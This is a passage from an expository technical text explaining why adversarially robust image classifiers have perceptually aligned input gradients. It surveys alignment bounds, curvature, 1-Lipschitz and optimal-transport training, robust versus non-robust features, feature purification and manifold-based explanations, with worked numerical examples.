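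Etmann and colleagues turned the formula into a measure that applies to any differentiable score $f$, the image–gradient alignment:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla f(x) \rangle|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

This is the length of the image's projection onto the direction of the gradient. In the linear case it equals the margin.

Most classifiers also add a constant $b$ to the score, so the margin no longer equals $\alpha(x)$. If $b = 20$, the poorly aligned weights $(4, -2)$ give a score of 24 and a margin of 5.37, while $\alpha$ stays at 0.89. In general, the margin is at most $\alpha(x) + |b|/\|w\|$. A large margin therefore requires alignment only if $|b|$ is small compared with $\|w\|$.

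### Extending the argument to ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. This divides the space of images into many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. If an image and the nearest decision boundary were in the same region, the margin would equal

$$\tilde\rho(x) = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{z_i(x) - z_j(x)}{\|\nabla z_i(x) - \nabla z_j(x)\|},$$

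where $i$ is the predicted class. The numerator is the lead that an attacker has to close, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which the attacker can close it. Etmann and colleagues call this quantity the linearized robustness. The region usually ends before the boundary, so in practice it is only an estimate. It was a good one in their experiments, where it correlated closely with the distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong search for the nearest adversarial example.

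A network without bias terms has a useful property: doubling all the pixel values doubles every logit, and more generally $f(ax) = a f(x)$ for any positive $a$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ and setting $a = 1$ gives Euler's theorem for such functions,

$$f(x) = \langle x, \nabla f(x) \rangle.$$

Now let $j$ be the class that attains the minimum above, and let $g^\dagger = \nabla z_i - \nabla z_j$. By Euler's theorem the lead $z_i - z_j$ equals $\langle x, g^\dagger \rangle$, so

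$$\tilde\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, g^\dagger \rangle|}{\|g^\dagger\|} = \alpha^\dagger(x).$$

The linearized robustness is again exactly an alignment, no matter how non-linear the network is. The alignment $\alpha^\dagger$ uses the difference between two logit gradients, whereas $\alpha$ uses only the gradient of the predicted class.

Real networks do have biases. For these, Etmann and colleagues prove that every logit splits into two parts:

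$$z_i(x) = \langle x, \nabla_x z_i(x) \rangle + \beta_i(x), \qquad \beta_i(x) = \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial b_k}(x)$$

The sum runs over all the network's biases $b_k$. Its value $\beta_i$ is constant within each region and plays the role of $b$ in the linear classifier. With $\beta^\dagger = \beta_i - \beta_j$ and $g = \nabla z_i$, this leads to the bound

$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha^\dagger(x) + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|} \;\le\; \alpha(x) + \|x\| \left\| \frac{g^\dagger}{\|g^\dagger\|} - \frac{g}{\|g\|} \right\| + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}.$$

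The term with $\beta^\dagger$ comes from the network's biases. The term with $\|x\|$ comes from using a single logit gradient, and it is small only if $g$ and $g^\dagger$ point in nearly the same direction. When both terms are small, a network with a large margin must have a large $\alpha$. But a large $\alpha$ doesn't guarantee a large margin, because the bound only limits the margin from above. The bound is therefore weak support for training that raises alignment directly, although *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) cites it for that purpose.

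### Measurements on digits and photographs

Etmann and colleagues tested the prediction on networks trained with a gradient-norm penalty, because varying the penalty's strength $\lambda$ produces networks that differ in robustness but are otherwise alike. They trained 16 small networks on MNIST, with $\lambda$ between 10 and 180,000. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 at several strengths between $10^4$ and $10^7$. They attacked 1,000 validation images per network with three methods and compared the distances with $\alpha$.

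On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median margin, regardless of the attack used to measure the margin. On MNIST, the median alignment also rose at first but levelled off among the most robust networks.

The results for individual images were less favourable to this explanation. Within a single MNIST network, images with larger margins had larger $\alpha$, but there was no visible correlation within any of the ImageNet networks in the series. The bound is supposed to hold for each image, so one would expect a correlation within each network if the margin drove the alignment. A stronger penalty could instead raise the margin and the alignment separately, which would produce the same trend in the medians.

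The ImageNet results also complicate the idea that gradients resemble images. The median of $\langle x, g \rangle$ was close to zero, so the gradient was about as likely to match the photograph's negative as the photograph. The absolute value in $\alpha$ discards the sign, so the rise in median alignment means that the inner products spread further from zero in both directions. This is compatible with edge-tracing, since outlines remain recognizable in a negative, but it isn't what the linear example suggests.

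### How much resemblance a margin requires

Even where the bound holds with no remainder terms, it asks for very little in high dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they lie between 0 and 1 and their root mean square is 0.5, the image has length 194. For a margin of 3, the cosine between image and gradient must be at least

$$\frac{3}{194} \approx 0.015,$$

which corresponds to an angle of 89.1 degrees. Only 0.02% of the gradient's squared length has to lie along the image, and the rest can be noise. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so the margin does force more resemblance than chance would produce, but far too little to explain a clean outline. To force a cosine of just 0.1, the margin would have to be about 19.

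The requirement is much stricter for small images. An MNIST digit with values between 0 and 1 has a length of roughly 9, so a margin of 2.4 requires a cosine of about 0.26. This may partly explain why the image-by-image correlation appeared on MNIST but not on ImageNet.

A second weakness is that $\alpha$ depends on how one represents colours, as Etmann and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example, with image $(3, 4)$ and weights $(4, 3)$, subtracting 3 from both pixel values changes the image to $(0, 1)$. Adding 21 to the score compensates exactly, so the classifier makes the same decisions. The margin is still 4.8 and the gradient is still $(4, 3)$, but $\alpha$ drops from 4.8 to 0.6. Subtracting the average colour from every image is a routine step in training, and it can change $\alpha$ without altering the gradient a person would look at.

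A high $\alpha$ doesn't guarantee an outline either. Suppose the values in a photograph have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A gradient with the same value at every pixel would look like a blank grey square, yet its cosine with the photograph would be 0.8. The problem on MNIST is different, because the background pixels are zero and contribute nothing to the inner product. Correctly marking where a stroke is missing therefore doesn't raise a gradient's $\alpha$.

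The most serious limitation is that a gradient can resemble the image without pointing towards any class. If the gradient were an exact multiple of the image, following it would only make the picture brighter or fainter. Following a robust classifier's gradients can turn a picture of one animal into another, so the gradients must contain something that the image does not. Alignment could at best explain why gradients trace edges. Explaining the change from one animal to another requires a gradient that points from one class towards another, as in accounts based on the difference between classes.

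### Networks that become more linear

Etmann and colleagues suggest that the correlation is missing on ImageNet because the networks are far from linear, which loosens the connection between margin and alignment. They also suggest that the penalty tightens this connection by making the networks more linear. In their least robust ImageNet network, the median size of $\langle x, g^\dagger \rangle$ was about 40% of the median lead $z_i - z_j$, while in the most robust networks it was almost 100%. The share of $\alpha^\dagger$ in the first bound also rose, from below 0.55 to almost 0.85. Alignment would then grow both because the margin gets larger and because more of the margin has to come from the linear part.

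On MNIST the opposite happened. The linear part accounted for nearly the whole lead until the median linearized robustness reached about 2.4, then fell quickly to less than half. Alignment levelled off at about the same point. After that, the networks apparently gained margin by increasing the constant parts of their logits, as $b = 20$ did in the two-pixel example. So the penalty doesn't always make a network more linear in this sense.

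*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) provides independent evidence that adversarial training flattens a network's loss. Fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples sharply reduced the curvature of its loss, meaning how quickly the loss gradient changes around an image. With pixel changes of up to 4 of 255 levels, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under a single gradient step and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD, whereas the fine-tuned one had 61.0% and 56.9%. The additional steps gained little against the fine-tuned network, as expected if the gradient hardly changes along the way.

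Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained a network to have low curvature without using any adversarial examples. Its accuracy under a PGD attack of up to 8 levels was 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for ordinary training. Low curvature is therefore a cause of robustness as well as a side effect.

But greater linearity doesn't make the explanation work in high dimensions. A linear classifier has no curvature, and its weights can still look like noise. Linearity makes the bound tight, but even a tight bound allows a cosine of 0.015 at a margin of 3.

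The part of the gradient that is perpendicular to the image may better explain the missing noise. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, point out that in a network without biases this part has no effect on the logits at that image, so reducing the training loss does not require removing it. For example, $(4, -3)$ is perpendicular to the image $(3, 4)$. Adding ten times this vector to the weights $(4, 3)$ gives $(44, -27)$, which leaves the score at 24 but reduces the margin from 4.8 to 0.47.

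Random noise on the input exposes the perpendicular part, because a noisy image isn't parallel to the original. Walker and colleagues show that penalizing the change in the logits under very faint Gaussian noise amounts to penalizing the squared size of all the logit gradients. Gradient penalties and training on noisy images are therefore connected, and both encourage the network to discard directions that don't affect the ordinary loss.

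They also prove a stronger result. Suppose the combined size of the logit gradients and constants at each training image is limited, and the network can adjust its loss on one training image without affecting the others. Then the loss is lowest when every logit gradient at a training image is a multiple of that image. Such a solution also has the largest possible margin among linear classifiers whose constants are not too large relative to their gradients.

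Datasets of photographs may not meet the second condition. Walker and colleagues expect it to hold when training examples are sparse, and they found less alignment on MNIST as they added more altered copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10, larger networks showed more alignment. Their ideal solution also shares the main limitation of $\alpha$, because the gradients for "cat" and "dog" at a training image would be the same picture at different strengths, and neither could be used to draw a cat or a dog.

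### Gradients that point at the nearest boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, also start from the decision boundary but compare the gradient with the boundary's direction instead of the image. At the boundary, the shortest way across is along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface. In a ReLU network, the gradient at an image may be perpendicular only to the extension of some distant piece of boundary that the image would never meet. If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, and the nearest boundary point $x'$ has normal $n$, then

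$$\|n - \nabla f(x)\| \le \lambda \|x - x'\|.$$

A smoother network therefore has a gradient that better reflects the boundary nearby.

Wang and colleagues checked this on 1,500 ImageNet images, using several attacks to find the nearest boundary point. The average difference between the gradients at the image and at the boundary was 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.41 for one adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ radius of 3. They didn't rescale the gradients to the same length before comparing them. Robust training also shortens gradients, which would reduce the difference even if the directions agreed no better.

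Their measurements of where gradients fall in the picture suggest that pointing at the boundary isn't enough to make a gradient perceptually aligned. In the ordinary network, 47% of the gradient's total lay inside the box people had drawn around the object. Replacing it with the gradient at the nearest boundary point left the figure at 47%. In the robust network, both figures were 60%. An ordinary network's boundaries seem to be no more meaningful than its gradients, which leaves unexplained why robust training turns the boundaries in a direction that people recognize.

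### 1-Lipschitz networks and optimal transport

One way to control the boundary's direction is to build it into the training objective. The method requires a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output can never change by more than the distance between two inputs:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|x - x'\|$$

If such a network classifies by the sign of $f$, an attacker has to move the image by at least $|f(x)|$ to bring $f(x)$ to zero, so $|f(x)|$ is a guaranteed lower bound on the margin. With several classes, the bound is the top score's lead over the second-highest, divided by $\sqrt{2}$, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Computing either bound takes one pass through the network. Engineers usually build the network from layers that can't enlarge a change in their input, since a chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz.

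The guarantee is exact if $f$ equals the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The gradient of a distance has length 1 almost everywhere and points straight away from the nearest boundary point. According to *Pay attention to your loss* (2021), the signed distance to the Bayes-optimal classifier's boundary gives the largest possible guarantees at maximum accuracy. Trained networks can come close to the signed distance for their own boundaries. In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), 1-Lipschitz networks output approximate distances, while an ordinary network's outputs quickly grew beyond 1,000 and could not be read as distances.

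Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, trained 1-Lipschitz networks with a loss from optimal transport. In optimal transport, one pairs the images of one class with those of the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. That smallest average, the Wasserstein distance, has a second formula:

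$$W(P_+, P_-) = \max_{f \text{ 1-Lipschitz}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_+}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_-}[f(x)]$$

Here $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of the two classes. The function that attains the maximum satisfies $f(x) - f(x') = \|x - x'\|$ for every pair $(x, x')$. Since $f$ can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, it must fall at exactly that rate along the straight line from $x$ to $x'$. Its gradient at $x$ therefore has length 1 and lies on that line, and moving against it from $x$ leads to $x'$, the partner in the other class.

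This function is a poor classifier on its own, because the scores of the two classes can overlap even when the classes are easy to separate. Serrurier and colleagues therefore added a hinge term, which penalizes images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_-}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_+}[f(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; m - y f(x))\right]$$

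The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and $m$ is the desired margin. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues later proved, in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2022), that the gradient of the best $f$ still points along the transport line. If the classes are at least $\epsilon$ apart and $m < 2\epsilon$, a single gradient step finds the nearest adversarial example, $x - f(x)\nabla f(x)$.

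The first paper trained a 1-Lipschitz network with a transport term in its loss to detect eyeglasses in photographs of faces, then attacked it until the prediction was about to change. The changes visibly added something around the eyes or erased the glasses, whereas those for an adversarially trained network were barely detectable. Two other 1-Lipschitz networks, trained with more conventional losses, needed visible changes, but these were hard to interpret and sometimes meaningless. A large guaranteed margin was apparently not enough to make the changes interpretable, and the transport term seems to have helped. However, the transport network was also more robust, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that term. Under a Carlini–Wagner attack with an $\ell_2$ length of 5, it kept 56% accuracy, compared with 29% and 33% for the other two 1-Lipschitz networks and 13% for the adversarially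 trained one.

The second paper extended the method to ImageNet, where a transport-trained ResNet-50 reached 67% accuracy, versus 75% for an ordinary one. Its saliency maps were cleaner, and they matched the regions people had marked as important better than the maps of more than 100 other networks did. To test whether the maps reflect what the network uses, Serrurier and colleagues replaced groups of pixels with noise and compared the drop in the score with each group's importance on the map. The correlation was 0.240 for the transport network and 0.004 for the ordinary one.

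Following the gradient gave recognizable changes on clothing, faces, and cats and dogs, but less clear ones on ImageNet. Serrurier and colleagues suspect this is because it is hard to define a transport plan for every pair among 1,000 classes. The use of pixel distance to pair images may also contribute. The pairing minimizes pixel differences, so the best partner for a cat on a lawn could be a dog on a similar lawn in a different pose. Images along the straight line between them would overlay the two animals instead of showing one plausible animal.

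These results give a reason for the gradient to point towards another class, which $\alpha$ does not. But the proofs concern the exact minimum of the transport loss. Adversarially trained and smoothed networks have aligned gradients without minimizing that loss, so the theorem doesn't explain their alignment. The theorem is also hard to extend to transformers, which many current image models use, because standard attention layers are not Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks.

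## Explanation by the loss of easily altered features

Tsipras and colleagues attribute the difference between ordinary and robust gradients to the features each network relies on. Researchers choose perturbations for adversarial training that are too small to matter to a viewer. A robust network has to ignore these perturbations as people do, so it can't depend on patterns that they would erase. On this view, it has to depend on patterns that people also use, and these show up in its gradient.

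The last step doesn't necessarily follow, because two observers who ignore the same features may still attend to different ones. The claim that robust training removes some features and keeps others is easier to make precise.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built a simple data model in which accuracy and robustness require different features. Each example has a label $y$ of 1 or −1, with equal probability, and $d + 1$ features:

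$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.04$. The first feature, $x_1$, is right 95% of the time. Each of the others has the correct sign 51.6% of the time, but their average is right more than 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier does best by relying on these weak features. An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta = 0.08$ can shift all the weak features until they follow exactly the distribution of the other class, which makes their average almost always wrong. The same attacker cannot flip the sign of $x_1$, because that would take a change of more than 1.

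Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this conflict. If its ordinary accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$, its accuracy against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p = 0.95$ the bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data can have at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. $x_1$ and the weak features disagree in about 5% of clean cases, where the weak features are right, and in about 95% of attacked cases, where $x_1$ is right. The factor of 19 is the ratio of these two rates. The classifier can't distinguish the two situations, so any rule that gets the clean cases right fails on 19 times as many attacked ones. More data wouldn't help, because the theorem holds even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

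The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so the model can also be used to predict gradients. Tsipras and colleagues analysed a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, with a weight vector of length 1. With ordinary training, at least half of the gradient's squared length comes from the weak features. Adversarial training gives every weak feature a weight of zero, so the gradient's only nonzero entry is for $x_1$. The classifier is then 95% accurate with or without an attack.

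They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by $\varepsilon$. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a classifier more robust than the adversarially trained one, so removing weak features was enough to create robustness in this case.

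### Patterns that predict the class but people can't see

Photographs don't come with a list of features, so Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a general definition. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst change in the allowed set $\Delta$:

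$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y f(x + \delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature, in their sense, meets the first condition but not the second. The definition does not refer to human vision, and whether a feature is robust depends on $\Delta$.

To find out whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled:

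1. Take a training image and pick a target class at random.
2. Change the image slightly, so that an ordinary network assigns it to the target class.
3. Label the changed image with the target class.

To a person, the labels seem unrelated to the pictures, but a new network trained on these CIFAR-10 images classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all images of one original class received the same wrong label, so learning from the visible content would lead the network to misclassify normal images. It still classified 43.7% correctly. The tiny perturbations must therefore have carried patterns that also predict the class in unaltered photographs.

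The apparent noise in an ordinary network's gradient may accurately show patterns that the network uses but people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation of such a network can't be both faithful to it and meaningful to people unless the way it is trained changes.

### Two Gaussians

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out how robust training changes the gradient when the two classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier predicts the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$, so its gradient is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives a large weight to any feature that varies little, even if the classes barely differ in it.

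For example, let $\mu = (1, 0.1)$, with variances of 1 and 0.01 and no correlation. Each feature's mean is exactly one standard deviation from zero, so either feature alone gives 84% accuracy. But an attacker can cancel the class difference in the second feature with a change of 0.1, whereas the first needs a change of 1. The gradient of the most accurate classifier is

$$\Sigma^{-1}\mu = (1, 10),$$

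which points almost entirely along the fragile feature. Now suppose that training adds independent noise of variance 1 to both features. The covariance becomes $\Sigma + I$, and the best direction for the noisy data is

$$(\Sigma + I)^{-1}\mu \approx (0.50, 0.10).$$

| | Clean training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between gradient and class difference | 79° | 5.5° |
| Distance from class mean to boundary | 0.20 | 1.00 |
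| Accuracy on clean data | 92% | 85% |
| Accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.51 | 1% | 69% |

The noise is much larger than the variance of the second feature, so the classifier no longer gains much from using that feature. Here the less accurate classifier has the better-aligned gradient.

The noise stands in for an $\ell_2$ attacker, and in this setting the substitution is exact. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give a formula for the classifier with the highest accuracy under attack, which they simplify from earlier work by Bhagoji and colleagues. Its weights are $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - z)$, where $z$ is the change within the attacker's limit that brings the class means closest together, measured relative to the covariance. For an $\ell_2$ ball smaller than $\|\mu\|$, solving for $z$ gives

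$$w = (\Sigma + tI)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \varepsilon = t\,\|w\|,$$

with $t$ growing as $\varepsilon$ grows. Setting $t = 1$ gives the direction in the example and $\varepsilon = 0.51$. A linear least-squares classifier with a penalty on its squared gradient has a direction of the same form. In this model, then, adversarial training, noise and gradient penalties all turn the gradient the same way, which fits the evidence that all three can produce clearer gradients in deep networks.

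The theorem of Ilyas and colleagues agrees in direction but not in detail. They find that robust training learns the true means but replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the attacker's strength. With $1/\lambda = 1$, the angle in the example would be 7.6° instead of 5.5°. One reason for the difference is that their attacker tries to make the data improbable under the fitted distributions, not to cause a wrong classification. They also limit the attack's average squared size instead of its size on each example, and they prove the formula only for sufficiently small attacks.

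Their theorem about gradients concerns the worst case. If the largest variance is $\kappa$ times the smallest, the cosine between gradient and class difference can be as low as

$$\frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{1 + \kappa},$$

and robust training reduces $\kappa$. The example has $\kappa = 100$ and a cosine of 0.198, exactly this minimum, so it shows the largest misalignment possible with those variances. For the classifier of Dan and colleagues one can prove more. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, increasing $t$ shrinks the angle for every choice of $\mu$, unless the gradient already lies along the class difference.

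### From the class difference to what people recognize

This mathematics does not depend on which feature is visible. If the second feature in the example were a thin outline that people find obvious, and the first a general shift in colour, robust training would discard the outline and keep the colour. The robust horse and zebra classifier that apparently relied on blue sky may be a real case, since a pattern can survive every allowed perturbation without belonging to the object.

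Robustness also depends on the attacker. Dan and colleagues compare two problems with unit noise, one with $\mu = \frac{6}{\sqrt{d}}(1, \dots, 1)$ and the other with $\mu = (6, 0, \dots, 0)$. The two are equally hard for an $\ell_2$ attacker. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $\varepsilon = 6/\sqrt{d}$ can reduce any classifier to guessing on the first problem, but barely affects the second when $d$ is large. In both cases $\Sigma = I$, so even ordinary training gives a gradient along the class difference. Drawn as images, these gradients would be a uniform grey square and a single bright pixel. A gradient aligned with the class difference is therefore recognizable only if the class difference is recognizable.

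For photographs, the average difference between two classes would usually be a blur. The Gaussian model also has the same gradient at every image. The model can help explain why following a robust gradient moves an image towards another class, but not why the gradient traces the edges of a particular dog.

Ilyas and colleagues provide more direct evidence that robust features are visible. They started from an unrelated image and changed its pixels until a network's last hidden layer responded as it did to a chosen photograph. The result resembled the chosen photograph when the network was robust, but looked more like the starting image when the network was ordinary, so invisible changes were enough to reproduce the ordinary network's response. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports a similar contrast on a dataset of organ scans, where the robust network's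 saliency maps were more anatomically meaningful.

The division between visible and invisible features isn't sharp, however. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed what labels a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, they chose the computer's label at a rate well above chance. People may therefore be able to see some of the patterns that fool networks if they look for them.

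The reconstructed images also test whether removing features is enough for robustness. Ilyas and colleagues made a training set from the robust network's responses, and ordinary training on it produced a classifier with some robustness. But *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports only 2.0% accuracy for this method on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by up to 8 of 255 levels, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Either the reconstruction leaves many fragile patterns in the images, or ordinary training produces weaknesses that don't come from the data's features.

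### Feature purification in nonlinear networks

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue for a weakness of the second kind in *Feature Purification*. They claim that adversarial training mostly removes a small contaminating part from each feature the network has already learned, rather than adding robust features or deleting non-robust ones.

In their model, an image is a combination of a few elementary patterns from a large dictionary:

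$$x = \sum_j z_j M_j + \xi$$

The patterns $M_j$ are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, only about $k$ of the $d$ coefficients $z_j$ are not zero, and $\xi$ is noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum $\sum_j w^\star_j z_j$. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that after ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network, many neurons have weights of roughly the form

$$w_i \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j' \neq j} w^\star_{j'} M_{j'},$$

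up to scale and slowly varying factors. The first part detects a single pattern. The rest, which they call a dense mixture, contains a trace of every other pattern.

Each step of gradient descent adds a little of the mixture because the mixture correlates with the label on average. A normal image contains few patterns and barely activates the mixture, so ordinary training does not remove it. A perturbation containing a little of every pattern activates it about $\sqrt{d}$ times as strongly for its length as a normal image does, which would be about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. Adversarial training supplies such perturbations, so the network reduces its loss by removing the mixture.

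A small change to each neuron can have a large effect on the input gradient, because the gradient is the sum of the active neurons' weights. For example, suppose $d = 3{,}072$ and $k = 18$, all unspecified constants are 1, and one neuron is active for each pattern in the image. In each neuron's weights, the clean part has length 1 and the mixture only 0.32. The clean parts of different neurons are perpendicular, so their sum has length $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$, but the mixtures are nearly identical and add up to a length of about 5.8. Removing the mixtures turns each neuron's weights by only 18° but the gradient by about 50°. The resulting gradient is a combination of patterns that are actually in the image.

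Unlike the Gaussian model, this explanation accounts for edge-tracing, because its gradient differs from image to image. It explains less well how following the gradient can add new patterns to an image. In the idealized network, a pattern missing from the image activates no neuron and contributes nothing to the gradient, so following the gradient would only strengthen or reverse patterns already there.

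Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of purification in deeper networks too. When they adversarially trained a ResNet-34 that had already learned CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%, while most neurons' weights stayed close to their earlier directions. Afterwards, the perturbations that fooled the network looked more like parts of real images. The proofs, however, cover only two-layer networks that were already trained before adversarial training began. Allen-Zhu and Li also acknowledge that natural images have much richer structure than a sparse combination of patterns.

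The theory doesn't necessarily conflict with the mislabelled-image experiment. When the noise $\xi$ is small, the mixture's direction predicts the label, even though the trained network hardly uses it on clean images. A new network could learn that direction from perturbed images and then use it to classify clean ones. Allen-Zhu and Li only conjecture that the experiment works in a similar way.

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, again treat robust and non-robust features as separate. In their data, a few patches of each image contain a strong, robust feature, such as a cat's ear, and many patches contain a weak, non-robust one that looks like noise. They prove that a two-layer convolutional network mainly learns the weak features in ordinary training and the strong ones in adversarial training.

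Their simulation shows why. Each image had one patch with a feature of strength 2 and fifteen patches with a feature of strength 1. Early in training, the growth rate depends on the sum of the cubed strengths, which is 8 for the strong feature and 15 for the weak ones. The network therefore learned the weak features first, even with adversarial training. But an attack of size 1.2 can cancel the weak features but not the strong one. After about 150 training steps, the weak features stopped growing and the strong one became dominant.

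Li and Li assume that the strong, robust features are the ones people notice, so their theorem can't show that people notice robust features. Their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers showed the expected change in what networks learn. But they used an adversarially trained network to construct the images that represented robust features, so the experiments tested the learning process, not whether people notice those features.

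More recent work considers superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models systematically drop non-robust features. It suggests that this happens because each feature an attacker can flip adds to the loss, and because these features interfere more with the others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition itself. If overlap is the main cause, an ordinary gradient could look noisy because it mixes many features, even if each feature is recognizable on its own.

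Some fragile directions may also correspond to no useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn to classify normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such cases "adversarial bugs". To the extent that these bugs add noise to ordinary gradients, robust training makes the gradients clearer by correcting errors in the decision boundary, not by giving up information about the class.

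## Explanation by insensitivity to unnatural changes

Some errors in an ordinary network's decision boundary may involve changes that natural images never undergo. For example, adding grain to a photograph of a cat moves it off the data manifold, and an ordinary training set contains no such images. The network may still respond strongly to the grain, which makes its input gradient look grainy too. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes that robust training mainly removes this sensitivity, leaving a gradient that points along the manifold, towards other natural-looking images.

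This would help explain why robust gradients trace edges. Shifting an object by a fraction of a pixel, or turning or stretching it slightly, is a natural change that mostly alters pixels along outlines, where brightness changes abruptly. Many directions in the tangent space therefore look like outlines when displayed as images.

### Tilted boundaries and tangent spaces

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, had already connected clear gradients with the data manifold. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Because it learns from natural images, its reconstructions should lie near the manifold. They attacked images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, and measured the distance between each attacked image and its reconstruction. On all three datasets, this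 distance was smaller when the attacked network had been adversarially trained, and stronger attacks during training reduced it further. However, the distance may partly measure graininess, since autoencoders tend to lose fine detail.

To explain the result, Kim and colleagues borrowed the idea of boundary tilting from Tanay and Griffin. Data vary very little in some directions, and an ordinary classifier's boundary can tilt along them until it passes close to the data. A small step off the manifold then crosses the boundary. In the two-Gaussian example, such tilting put the ordinary gradient at 79° to the class difference. Kim and colleagues conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt. They observed this in small networks trained on two-dimensional data, where training against a stronger attacker removed more of the tilt.

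They also checked whether the gradients reflect what the network uses. They blanked out the CIFAR-10 pixels with the largest gradients, trained a new network on the altered images and measured the drop in accuracy. In a second test, they blanked out the pixels with the smallest gradients instead. In general, networks trained against stronger attackers ranked the pixels better but classified clean images less accurately.

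Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, turned the idea into a general claim: a saliency map is more structured and explanatory the more of it lies in the tangent space. To test this, they needed images with a known manifold. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST and used its second half to generate new digits from 10 random numbers each. The new digits lie on a 10-dimensional surface in a space of 1,024 pixel values, and the derivatives of the generator give the exact tangent space at each one. For a gradient $g$, with $P_x$ the projection onto the tangent space at $x$, they computed the fraction

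$$\frac{\|P_x\, g\|}{\|g\|}.$$

A random vector would have a fraction of about $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.1$. The average was 0.31 for an ordinary network and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also raised the fraction on CIFAR-10 and two sets of medical images. But even on simple digits, the robust gradient was far from tangent, because a fraction of 0.68 in length still leaves 54% of the squared length off the manifold.

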